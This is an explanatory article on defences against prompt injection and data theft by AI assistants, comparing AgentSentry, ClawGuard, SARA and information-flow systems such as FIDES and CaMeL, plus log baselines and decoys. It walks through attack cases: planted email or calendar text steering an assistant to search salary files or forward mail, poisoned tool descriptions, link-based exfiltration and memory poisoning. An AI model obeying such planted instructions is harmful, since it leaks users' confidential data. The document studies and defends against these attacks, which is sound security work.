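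One AgentDojo case closely resembles the payroll example. A user wanted to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted text telling the assistant to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the evidence. The assistant looked up a contact and proposed the lunch event, and AgentSentry allowed both calls because the assistant also proposed them with the planted text removed. It then proposed reading the unread email, but only when the planted text was present, so AgentSentry withheld that call. The assistant finished arranging the lunch without opening the mail.

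Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks in 949 cases on each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-Max. They calculate that the true success rate on similar cases could still be as high as 0.39%. AgentSentry interfered with two to five of the 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. On harmless tasks with Qwen3-Max, it raised the average number of model calls from 4.49 to 8.04 and the average time from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds.

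Attacks were harder to stop in longer tasks. In a separate set of 96 attacks, where the planted text took effect after a delay or came in pieces, 11 succeeded. Half of these attacks left the final message and its recipient unchanged but made the assistant gather more material than the user had asked for, which is close to the problem of unwanted retrieval. Of those 48 attacks, 7 succeeded, and 43 did when the researchers turned off the comparison across successive tool returns. Each extra lookup may seem acceptable by itself, so a host that checks every call separately can miss the pattern.

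AgentSentry was also tested against attacks aimed at its mechanism. It stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended assistant. The other two succeeded because they supplied a false recipient as ordinary data, with no instruction for AgentSentry to find and delete.

### Writing the rules before the assistant reads anything

ClawGuard checks each call against a set of rules instead of trying to determine what caused it. The model writes the rules from the employee's request before the first tool call, when no outside text has yet entered its context. They cover commands and tools, file locations, and web destinations. For a summary of suppliers' email, the rules might allow mailbox searches but no file searches or outside addresses. The employee can correct the rules before they take effect, and her employer can add general prohibitions that override them.

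Once the assistant starts work, software compares each call with the list. It runs permitted calls, blocks forbidden ones, and pauses any call the list doesn't cover until the employee approves it. If she doesn't answer in time, the software blocks the call. The planted email can still cause the model to propose the salary search, but it can't change the list, which was set before the model read the email.

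The pause is a weak point in this case because the employee works on payroll, so a request to approve a search for "salary" might look normal to her. The rules would probably also miss a planted instruction to look for a bank letter in her mailbox, because the list already permits mailbox searches and wouldn't usually limit the search terms.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five recent models in OpenClaw, an assistant that can run on the user's own machine. The models already withstood most attacks planted in web pages and other fetched content, and ClawGuard raised the share withstood to at least 99.08%. There was more room for improvement on attacks planted in tool descriptions. On MCPTox, one test set of such attacks, the models withstood an average of 62.10% with no defence, 70.32% with MELON, 80.00% with Task Shield and 89.50% with ClawGuard.

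Some of the other methods don't protect against poisoned tool descriptions. AttriGuard rewrites only what tools return, so a poisoned description would be present in both runs and the call it prompted would probably be allowed. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious tool descriptions from AgentSentry's scope. In Microsoft's finance team example, a changed description made the assistant collect unpaid invoices. A rule written from the analyst's question would have had a better chance of catching that.

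ClawGuard adds much less overhead than repeating a step, using about 5% more tokens on ordinary work. If nobody approved any paused calls, the assistant retained 87.4% of the performance it had without ClawGuard. This rose to 95.1% when the user could approve up to three calls per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, probably because they involve more destinations that nobody can list in advance. The loss was also greater with weaker models, ranging from 8.1% for GPT-5.4 to 21.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with no approvals. The researchers think this is because stronger models write more precise rules.

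The 95.1% shouldn't be grouped with the attack figures. In the security tests, Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every paused call. An employee who approves calls to get her work done may also approve the attacker's call, and the tests don't measure how often that would happen.

### When the user hands control to the text

Suppose the employee says, "Do what our accountants' email asks." The email asks for the current salary list, so the assistant searches for the salary file, as she wanted. An attacker who had written the same email would have wanted the same search.

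A judge would probably approve the search, because it contributes to the request. A re-run would probably approve it too, because the neutralised email still reports that the accountants want the salary list, and the employee has told the assistant to do whatever the email asks. ClawGuard can't write a useful list of permitted files before anyone has read the email, so it has to allow a broad range of files or keep asking the employee.

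He and colleagues treat this as a limit of the approach, and I don't see how the comparison could settle it.

The comparison can show that the employee authorised the assistant to follow the email's instructions, but not that the email is genuine. The main tests excluded such cases, along with attacks that only change what the assistant writes. Together these made up 62 of AgentDojo's 944 combinations of task and attack.

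Most real requests delegate less than this. One of their examples is a request to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language legitimately determines which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize adding Carol as a recipient, and a re-run can still catch an attempt to do so.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) starts from this kind of partial handover. It argues that retrieved text may prompt an action without having the authority to approve it, and that a defence should therefore record the two separately. Its method, SARA, works roughly as follows:

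1. Before the assistant starts, a model turns the user's request into a contract that states which kinds of action the user permits, on what, and for whom.
2. A separate model reads each tool result without seeing the request. If the text urges an action, SARA records the action and details such as the recipient. It doesn't treat the text as malicious, because honest emails urge actions too.
3. After that, SARA reviews every call that would change or send something. The call must fall within the contract, follow from earlier permitted steps, and have an acceptable source for each of its details.
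4. If a detail first appeared in text that urged an action, seeing it again later doesn't make it acceptable. It needs support from the user's request.

Suppose the employee narrows her instruction to "Send our accountants the payroll document their email asks for." The contract permits sending a payroll document to the accountants. If SARA encounters a planted instruction to send a copy to another address, it refuses because the employee's request doesn't support that recipient. It still refuses if the same address later turns up in a contact list.

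The salary list itself goes through only if the reviewing model classifies it as covered by her wording. If an attacker impersonates the accountants convincingly, the contract may permit everything the attacker wants. Requests that hand over control without any limit are outside the scope of both SARA and AttriGuard.

With GPT-4o-mini, SARA reduced attack success from 15.79% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.07% to 0.17% on AgentDyn, the benchmark where the assistant must follow some helpful third-party instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 33.28% to 0.62% on AgentDojo and from 30.91% to 0.63% on AgentDyn. These are the developers' own results. Part of the reduction comes from the check on each call's details. Without that check's veto, attack success on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini rose to 2.49%, although the assistant also completed slightly more harmless tasks.

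AgentDyn gives some idea of how much these defences reduce the number of harmless tasks an assistant completes when outside instructions are a normal part of the work. GPT-4o-mini completed 65.01% of the harmless tasks without a defence, 56.03% with SARA, 52.24% with ClawGuard, 48.94% with MELON and 47.04% with AttriGuard. Even SARA, which reduced completion the least, stopped the assistant from finishing about one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do.

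### Results from rival teams

Most of the low attack rates above were reported by the defences' own developers. Rival teams have re-tested several of the methods on AgentDojo. In the table, the GPT-4o figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the GPT-4o-mini figures come from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*. The results for AgentSentry and SARA still come from their developers.

| Method | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: harmless tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | GPT-4o-mini: harmless tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: checking calls per attacked task |
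|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.17% | 78.35% | 15.79% | 72.46% | 0 |
| Task Shield | 4.93% | 71.13% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| MELON | 0.95% | 56.70% | 0.85% | 63.77% | 5.13 |
| AttriGuard | 4.15% | 73.20% | 0.48% | 59.06% | 6.76 |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76.29% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| ClawGuard | Not tested | Not tested | 4.54% | 68.84% | 2.45 |
| SARA | Not tested | Not tested | 0.06% | 66.67% | 2.42 |

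AttriGuard no longer has a perfect score in either set. The GPT-4o-mini tests used 882 cases per attack wording, the same number He and colleagues kept after exclusions. Zhang and colleagues used all 949 cases in their version of the benchmark. This difference in cases may explain some of the gap between 0.48% and 4.15%, though the models and attack wordings also differed.

It is even less clear how much useful work each defense blocks. With GPT-4o, AttriGuard preserved much more useful work than MELON, but with GPT-4o-mini it preserved less. A company choosing between them would learn more from testing both on a few hundred of its own harmless requests than from either column. In each team's tests, its own method had the lowest attack success rate of the methods in the table, which is a good reason to wait for an independent comparison.

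### Reads that the scores leave out

As with the filter tests, a low attack success rate doesn't show how often the salary file went unread. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* explicitly doesn't count a read by itself as a successful attack.

SARA also checks reads less strictly than other calls. It fully reviews a search only if outside text has included an instruction to use the same tool and the search terms can't come directly from the user's request. The planted email in the payroll example should meet both conditions, provided the model that reads the emails detects the instruction. If the model misses it and no other text has included an instruction to take an action, the search runs without a full review.

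AttriGuard checks every proposed call, including reads, and AgentSentry withheld a read in the lunch example. These designs are better suited to protecting data before retrieval than one that concentrates on calls that send or change data. But to know how well they do this, a security team would need a different score, the share of unrequested reads that the host stopped before the source system answered.

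### Theft without a new call

These methods check connector calls, so they can't stop an attack that needs no further call. In EchoLeak, and in the payroll employee's question about salary bands, the data is already in the context and can leave through a link or an image address in the answer. When the model proposes no further call, AttriGuard returns the answer immediately without running its comparison.

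AgentSentry is the closest to an exception, because it can compare written answers as well as calls. But in its tests, an attack counts as successful only when an unauthorised action takes effect in an outside system, so they give little evidence about whether it would catch salaries hidden in a link.

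## Following trust and sensitivity labels along the path

An ordinary answer can leak the salary figures if they are already in the context, so the host has to check answers as well as calls. Information-flow control does this by labeling everything in the context with where it came from and who may see it. The host only has to compare labels, without judging whether an email looks malicious or a call seems reasonable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the method to Denning's work in 1976.

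### Two labels and two rules

Every item the assistant reads carries two labels, one for how trusted its source is and one for how confidential the item is. In the payroll example, the employee's request is trusted, and email from outside the company is untrusted. The salary file is highly confidential, and it is trusted because only payroll staff can edit it.

The context takes the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality of anything in it. If T(x) is the trust level of item x and C(x) is its confidentiality, the labels of the context H are

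T(H) = min T(x) and C(H) = max C(x), over every item x in H

One untrusted email therefore makes the whole context untrusted. This rule is strict because anything in the context can influence the model's next action, and the host can't see which parts did. Reading trusted material afterwards doesn't restore the trust level.

Two rules follow:

- The read rule: once the context is untrusted, the assistant may not open restricted data unless the user approves.
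- The send rule: the assistant may not send anything to a recipient who isn't cleared for the context's confidentiality level.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses rules closely related to these. Its version of the read rule covers every "consequential" call, such as a bank transfer, and each company decides which calls count. A company that wants to stop the assistant from reading the salary file has to classify restricted reads as consequential. If it includes only calls that send or change something, the assistant can still open the file.

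Their confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers instead of a level. When two items are combined, only the people who may read both may read the result. If Ann and Bo may read one document and Bo and Cy may read another, only Bo may read a summary of the two.

### The payroll request under the rules

Suppose the company clears outside addresses for general material but not for anything highly confidential. The attack would then go like this:

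| Step | Label of the new material | Context afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee asks for a summary of suppliers' email | Trusted, general | Trusted, general | Work starts |
| The assistant fetches 14 emails | Untrusted, general | Untrusted, general | Allowed, because the mail isn't restricted |
| The assistant proposes a search for the salary file | None | Untrusted, general | Refused under the read rule |
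| The employee approves the search anyway | Trusted, highly confidential | Untrusted, highly confidential | The file opens |
| The answer contains a link to an outside server | None | Untrusted, highly confidential | Refused under the send rule |

The host refuses the salary search without detecting the attack, and would refuse it even if all 14 emails were harmless. An attacker who rewrites the email 500 times gets the same refusal each time, which is the main advantage over a filter or a judge model.

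The send rule also covers theft that needs no new call. If the employee asks how the new salary bands compare with some emails about pay, the assistant is allowed to open the salary file and then the emails. The context is now highly confidential, so the host has to remove any link or image address that leads outside the company.

This works only if the host treats an answer as a way of sending data. By default, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check the rules just before tool calls, but they note that the same check can run on every action the assistant proposes, including its final answer. A company would need that wider setting to stop an attack like EchoLeak.

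### A harmless request that the rules also stop

Suppose the company's outside accountants email a question about one person's pay, and the employee asks her assistant to look up the answer and reply. Reading the email makes the assistant's context untrusted, so the read rule stops it from opening the salary file. If she approves the read, the send rule stops the reply unless the company has cleared the accountants for salary data.

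The assistant could satisfy the read rule by opening the salary file before the email, but it doesn't know whose pay to look up until it has read the email. Costa and colleagues call this kind of task data dependent, because the right calls depend on what earlier calls return. They count 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo as data dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

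The rules therefore make an assistant complete far fewer harmless tasks when it keeps everything in one context. Across AgentDojo's four areas, an assistant using GPT-4o completed an average of 84.3% of these tasks without the rules and 41.9% with them.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

One way to reduce this loss is to keep the emails out of the main model's context. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but doesn't read untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools, so an instruction planted in it can't make the model search for anything.

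Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, uses this split. TechSpot says the planning model writes its actions in a stripped-down version of Python. For the supplier summary, the program would fetch the week's mail, pass it to the reading model and show the employee the result. No step would open the salary file, and the planted email couldn't add one. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from, and can block a step or ask the user before a sensitive value goes somewhere risky. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison wrote that CaMeL ended a period of "alarmingly little progress."

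FIDES hides material only when it needs to:

1. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the context, the host stores it and gives the planning model a placeholder name.
2. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing what it contains.
3. If somebody has to read the text, a separate model without tools does so, and the host stores its answer under another placeholder.
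4. The planning model can open a placeholder, but the context then takes on the label of the contents, and the rules apply as before.

The system can also limit the reading model's answers. If it can answer only yes or no, the planted text can influence only one bit, and a company might reasonably let the planning model act on that. For the accountants' question, the reading model could be restricted to picking one name from the staff list. With 500 employees, the choice carries at most about nine bits, which is too little to hold an instruction but enough to look up the right person's pay. A misleading email could still cause the model to pick the wrong person, and the send rule would still apply to the reply.

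By the researchers' own count after inspecting the AgentDojo results, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended assistant and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which the researchers attribute to scoring errors and to actions their rules deliberately permit. With the placeholders but without the rules, 21 attacks succeeded, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a placeholder and following the instructions inside.

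FIDES completed an average of 50.0% of harmless tasks, far fewer than an assistant with no protection. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant under the same rules, which is the comparison given in the paper's summary. With o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled placeholders better, that lead grew to 16%.

The rules are meant to stop some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. This hands control to the file, which also causes trouble for checks on individual calls. Other tasks failed because the model made mistakes, such as confusing one placeholder with another.

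### Passing on fewer labels

Another approach lets the main model read untrusted text but doesn't pass the text's untrusted label on to everything that follows. Suppose the employee has her summary and then asks, in the same conversation, to open the salary file. Under the plain rules, she would have to approve the read because the suppliers' emails are still in the context, even though they are unrelated to her new request.

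*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a screener that picks out the parts of the conversation the next step needs. The screener is either a language model acting as a judge or a small trained network that estimates relevance from a model's attention weights. Here it would pick her new request and leave out the emails. The host would blank out the emails before the model writes its tool call, so the remaining context would be trusted and the file would open without approval.

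The blanking makes the screener's mistakes fairly safe, because an untrusted email can't influence the call without its label counting. If the screener includes an email that the step didn't need, the employee gets an unnecessary approval request. If it leaves out something necessary, the assistant may fail at the task.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules. Its headline loss of only 2% of useful work was measured during attacks. Without attacks, the loss was 7.4% with the attention-based screener and 10% with the judge. It did worst on Slack tasks, completing 33% with the screener and 22% with the judge, because many of those tasks involve reading an untrusted web page and then acting on it. Every doubtful call was refused in these tests, so RTBAS would have completed more work with a user approving the legitimate ones.

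Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 test cases about private data leaking by accident, for example in an assistant that books flights and has access to the user's passport number. A system that asks for confirmation before every call asked needlessly in 11 of these cases. RTBAS with the judge asked needlessly in 3, but failed to ask in 4 others where it should have.

*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attaches labels to smaller pieces. It builds a graph of the work so far, whose links show what led to each tool choice and each parameter. It also keeps a register of what each tool reads and changes behind the scenes. In the payroll case, the mail search would be linked to the employee's request and the salary search to the planted email. Only the salary search would inherit the untrusted label, so AgentArmor could refuse it and let the rest continue.

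AgentArmor relies on a language model to work out these links. If the planted email causes the model to attribute the salary search to the employee's request, the search gets the wrong label and goes ahead. A similar mistake in RTBAS would usually only block some useful work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in AgentArmor and offer a setting that controls whether the assistant may follow instructions in a file when the user asks it to. Forbidding this stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate tasks.

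| Method | Who tested it | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Its developers | Fell from 152 to 0 | Fell from 84.3% to 50.0% |
| CaMeL | AgentArmor's developers | 0% | Fell from 73% to 48% |
| RTBAS | Its developers | None that broke its rules | Fell by 7.4% or 10%, depending on the screener |
| AgentArmor | Its developers | Fell from 41% to 3% | Fell from 73% to 72% |

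The rows can't be read as a ranking because the teams used different labels, rules and test settings. The CaMeL result comes from a rival team, which had a reason to favor its own method. That team also measured a running time of 46.72 seconds for CaMeL and 20.89 for AgentArmor. AgentArmor's 3% is somewhat uncertain too, since other experiments in the same paper give 4% and 5.2% with GPT-4o. It is still believable that methods which don't need a model to judge what influenced what generally give the strongest protection but cause the largest drop in completed tasks.

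More recent work tries to reduce that loss. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into a call and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, with an assistant built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the labels that strict tracking had attached needlessly, with a miss rate of 3.9%. No attacker's call got past the trust rule in that test. These results are encouraging, but a company using the method would have to accept that it sometimes drops a label it should have kept.

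*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, which is aimed more at people who talk an assistant into revealing private records. Ordinary code keeps a list of every protected record the assistant has encountered. Before a message goes out, a checker compares it with all these records, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied text. The paper criticises FIDES for leaving all enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe a separate policy engine that checks each call. The model in FIDES chooses which placeholders to open, but it can't remove a label.

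### Rules for a whole assistant

Many companies have no labels on most of their files. They can still apply the same reasoning to the assistant as a whole. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one assistant all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The payroll assistant can open the salary file, read email from strangers, and include links in its answers. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this theft.

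Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison's *Prompt injection* series covered in November 2025, uses a similar list to limit how assistants are designed. An assistant that works without supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, can reach sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person has to supervise. The last property is broader than Willison's equivalent because it includes actions such as deleting files, which do damage without sending anything out.

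A security team can apply either test by going through a list of connectors, which is much less work than labelling a million documents. The drawback is that both tests are based on what an assistant could do. One that could read outside email counts as exposed even on a day when it reads none, whereas a label changes only when such an email enters the context.

Neither test is designed to stop the assistant from reading sensitive data. An assistant that can read outside email and the salary file but can't send data out passes both tests, and a planted email could still make it open the file. The salary figures would then be in the assistant's context but couldn't leave it, as long as the company has also blocked less obvious ways to send data out, such as web search.

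A host could also apply the trifecta to each conversation. It would allow links and outgoing messages at first, then disable them once the conversation contained both private data and untrusted text. This needs only two yes-or-no markers per conversation. It would have blocked the link in the payroll example without restricting most of the employee's other conversations.

### Where the labels come from

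If the labels are correct, the wording of an attack doesn't matter, so an attacker's best chance is a wrong label. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. That is a reasonable way to test whether the rules work, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The source of an email is a useful starting point. Mail servers can use the DMARC standard to check whether a message really came from the domain it claims. But a colleague may forward a supplier's email, which puts a stranger's text in a message from a trusted address. RTBAS had a similar problem with one AgentDojo attack, which sat in text that the user had supposedly written. The text therefore carried a trusted label, and RTBAS didn't track it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the guarantees "are only as good as the labels provided and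 the policies enforced."

Confidentiality labels can also be missing or wrong. If nobody has labelled the salary file, the read rule doesn't apply to it, and the assistant can open it even after reading untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but concede that people may have shared it more widely.

They also mention that a document's label could be raised to trusted after a prompt injection filter passes it. This would save a lot of work, but if the filter misses an attack, as Microsoft's missed the EchoLeak email, the attacker's text gets a trusted label and the read rule no longer protects the salary file.

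FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. In Microsoft's example of the finance team, the hidden instruction to collect thirty invoices was in a tool description, so it would have entered the context as trusted text and the read rule would have allowed the lookup. The send rule might still have helped, because the host would have refused to send the invoices if they carried a label that the outside server wasn't cleared for.

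### Every connector has to be covered

A single connector that returns unlabelled results can undo the protection, because the host has to guess their labels. It either lets planted text through by marking the results as trusted or blocks later work by marking them as untrusted. The most likely gap is a server that an employee installed on her own machine, since the company may not know about it.

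Anything an assistant writes, including memories, calendar events and documents, should also keep the labels of the context in which it was written. FIDES does this for data that its tools write. In Radware's ZombieAgent attack, a malicious file got ChatGPT to save the attacker's rules in its memory. If an assistant reads its memory back as trusted, the attacker's text is labeled as more trusted in the next conversation than it was in the last one.

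Labels don't help against a thief who uses a stolen token to bypass the host, or against a malicious server that copies data after a permitted call. Wang and colleagues exclude from AgentArmor's scope tools that misreport what they return.

Even with complete coverage, FIDES restricts only direct flows of data. Someone might still learn a little about a confidential document by seeing which calls the assistant makes. Preventing that would essentially mean banning any call with publicly visible effects after the assistant has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Chinaei argues in *Causality Laundering* (April 2026) that refusals can also reveal information.

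### When strict labels spread

The context's labels can only become stricter. If each item an assistant reads had a 10% chance of being untrusted, the chance that the context was still trusted after 14 items would be 0.9^14, or about 23%. By the end of a long conversation, the context is probably untrusted and highly confidential, so the assistant needs approval to open restricted files and can't write to anyone outside.

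Researchers call this label creep. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it may make assistants unusable without safe, automatic ways to relax labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each input. It also lists a more basic unsolved problem, how finely to divide the context when a model reads it as one stream of text.

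A company can slow the spread of labels by dividing the work among several assistants, each with its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with over 9,000 invented tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each. They measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. The simulation used no language model, and a real system wouldn't necessarily block every such call, so the results are better for comparing designs than for predicting how much work a company would lose.

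With five assistants and four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator picked up every label that passed through it. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated assistants reduced the spread of labels. In the payroll example, one assistant might handle salary data and another outside mail.

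Using more assistants also helped, but it created more connections to monitor. If every assistant can talk to every other, 5 assistants have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Even the best layout left many calls under a strict label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't solve the problem.

The remaining option is declassification, a deliberate decision to lower a label. The average salary in a department of 50 people might be safe to share even though each individual salary isn't. But a planted instruction could prompt the release. Costa and colleagues point out that if a system allows exceptions to the send rule only while the context is still trusted, it can assume those exceptions are intentional. The employee could then send the average to the accountants if she had asked for it before her assistant opened any outside email.

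## Spotting misuse through access patterns and decoy records

When a thief uses a stolen access token to bypass the host, the source system can still log which account looked up what, when, and how much data came back. A defender can compare those lookups with the account's usual ones, or plant decoy records and watch for anyone opening them. Neither method needs the text of emails or prompts, so both work with logs that omit it, such as Copilot's audit log.

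### What normal access looks like

A baseline summarizes past lookups. Baselines work best when the company keeps a separate one for each combination of user, assistant and connector, because payroll staff and engineers open different files. The table compares a hypothetical baseline for the payroll employee with the supplier-email attack.

| What the baseline covers | Her last three months | The attack |
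|---|---|---|
| Sources touched | Mail, invoices, contracts, salaries | Mail and salaries |
| Items per request | Usually 5 to 20 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 1 file lookup in 20 was highly confidential | One highly confidential file |
| Hour | 08:00 to 18:00 | 09:14 |
| Combinations | Never outside mail and the salary file in one request | Outside mail and the salary file in one request |

Only the combination is unusual, because opening the salary file is part of her job.

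A simple surprise score turns "unusual" into a number:

surprise = −log₂ P(source | user, connector)

P is the estimated probability that this user's next lookup through this connector goes to this source. One way to estimate it is (n + 1) / (N + K), where n is the number of earlier lookups in that source, N is the total across all sources, and K is the number of sources. Without the added 1, a source the user had never opened would have a probability of zero and an infinite score.

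Suppose her assistant has made 400 file lookups in a store with 100 folders:

- The invoices folder had 124 of them. P is 125/500, or 25%, and another lookup there scores 2 bits.
- The folder on a planned merger had none. P is 1/500, or 0.2%, and a first lookup scores about 9 bits.
- The salary folder had 24. P is 25/500, or 5%, and the lookup the attacker wants scores about 4.3 bits.

An alert threshold of 8 bits would catch the merger lookup but miss the salary theft. Lowering it to 4 bits would catch the theft but also flag her ordinary salary work.

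Scoring combinations works better here. If none of 200 earlier requests that read outside mail also opened the salary file, a similar estimate puts the chance of the next one doing so at 1/202, or about 7.7 bits. But honest work produces new combinations all the time because, as Kumar points out, one question about a customer can draw on several systems. A hundred folders form 4,950 pairs, and 200 requests that each touch three folders can cover at most 600 of them. A company could reduce false alarms by scoring only combinations of outside text with highly confidential data.

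Broad access makes the score much less useful. If a shared assistant serves the whole company and spreads its lookups evenly over 100 folders, every lookup scores about 6.6 bits, so none stands out. Averaging the scores also hides a single unusual read. If 200 lookups in a day average 2 bits, one more at 9 bits raises the average to only 2.03.

### Counting events

A volume threshold is even simpler than a baseline. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's June 2026 playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as an outlier worth checking. Microsoft warns that power users, automated workflows and testing can produce similar numbers. TechInformed gives no false positive rate for the rule, so a company would have to measure it on its own staff.

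The payroll theft might not add to this count, because it would probably be logged in the same record as the summary the employee had asked for. A patient thief could also make 50 requests every hour, or 1,200 a day, without crossing the threshold. The rule is better suited to catching someone who copies a lot of data quickly.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It belonged to the sales-software company Salesloft and held access tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 thieves obtained those tokens and queried Salesforce directly, without needing prompt injection.

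The thefts ran from about 8 to 18 August, according to a report by Google's threat researchers, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves counted accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August they also used tokens for Drift's email connector to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

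Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, later published a timeline from its logs:

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the thieves did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed every kind of record |
| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up how support cases are structured, then ran a broad query on them |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up the limits on automated requests |
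| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a new address and began a bulk export of the cases |
| 17th, 11:15 | Finished the export and deleted the job that had run it |

The bulk export took just over three minutes, but it began about four and a half days after the first login. A website chat agent presumably has little reason to list every kind of record or count all the users, so a baseline for that connector might have raised an alarm on the 12th, before the thieves read any support cases. By the evening of the 13th, they had received a fairly large response. Cloudflare doesn't describe what Drift normally did in the account, so it's unclear how high these lookups would have scored.

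A limit on the number of requests would probably have missed the theft. Cloudflare's timeline lists only about twenty actions over nine days, although it may not include every query, and the thieves took the text of the support cases in a single job. Counting the records returned would have worked better. Cloudflare also thinks the thieves looked up the request limits to stay below them and avoid detection.

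Larsen and colleagues report that the logs survived the job's deletion, so evidence of the theft remained. They advise customers to review the Drift account's logins and the queries it ran. They also list the labels that the thieves' programs sent to identify themselves, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A new label on an old connection is easy to detect, but a careful thief can copy the usual label.

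Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned that it was affected only when the two companies told it on the 23rd, six days after the export. It then found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. Cloudflare's logs let it reconstruct the theft almost to the second, but they hadn't led anyone there to stop it. Cloudflare concedes that logs of traffic between two outside services are hard to collect, and recommends alerts for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places.

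### Stolen connections in 2026

A company can't build a baseline for a connection it doesn't know about. In April 2026, Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company, disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to a Context.ai statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). The attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then read customers' environment variables, settings that can contain passwords and keys. Vercel later found more affected accounts partly by searching its logs for reads of those variables.

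In May, attackers broke into Composio, which runs connectors for other companies' AI products. Composio (2026) says they got into an internal AI tool that monitored its systems, used it to reach the software that repairs broken connectors, and eventually ran their own code. They obtained 5,001 GitHub connections and 12 Gmail connections. Composio doesn't say whether prompt injection was involved.

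In its response, Composio used a baseline as an inline check. It restricted each customer's existing API keys to the network addresses that customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. This would block a thief using a stolen key from any other address, but it would also block an honest customer who used a VPN or whose address had changed. Composio had to explain those refusals in its FAQ.

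The attackers who broke into Klue in June were much more conspicuous. Klue is a market intelligence platform that connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* mentions nearly 1,000 data requests in 15 minutes, a rate of about 4,000 an hour, and theft that continued for more than six hours in some networks. A Salesforce request isn't the same as a Copilot event, but almost any volume rule would have caught this. Klue detected suspicious activity on 12 June, a day after the break-in. By the time it alerted customers on the 13th, the attackers had already begun querying their accounts, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026).

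Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that the attackers got in with a long-dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. Klue should have deleted it, but a forgotten credential normally has no activity, so even a single login with one is worth an alarm.

### Records that nobody should open

A decoy applies the same logic on purpose. The company creates something false that no proper task needs, so any touch is a strong sign of misuse. The idea is much older than AI assistants, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on it from 2002. There are several things a company could plant:

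- A decoy record might be a file of invented directors' bonuses, with an alarm when anyone opens or exports it.
- A decoy credential might be a false cloud key in a support case, with an alarm when anyone tries to log in with it.
- A decoy tool might be a function in the assistant's tool list that claims to export all staff records, with an alarm when the model calls it.

A decoy key would probably have worked against the Drift thieves, because they searched the stolen data for keys. Cloudflare also saw them test a customer's API token on 9 August, though it doesn't know where that token came from. But a decoy key raises an alarm only when the thief tries it, after exporting the data.

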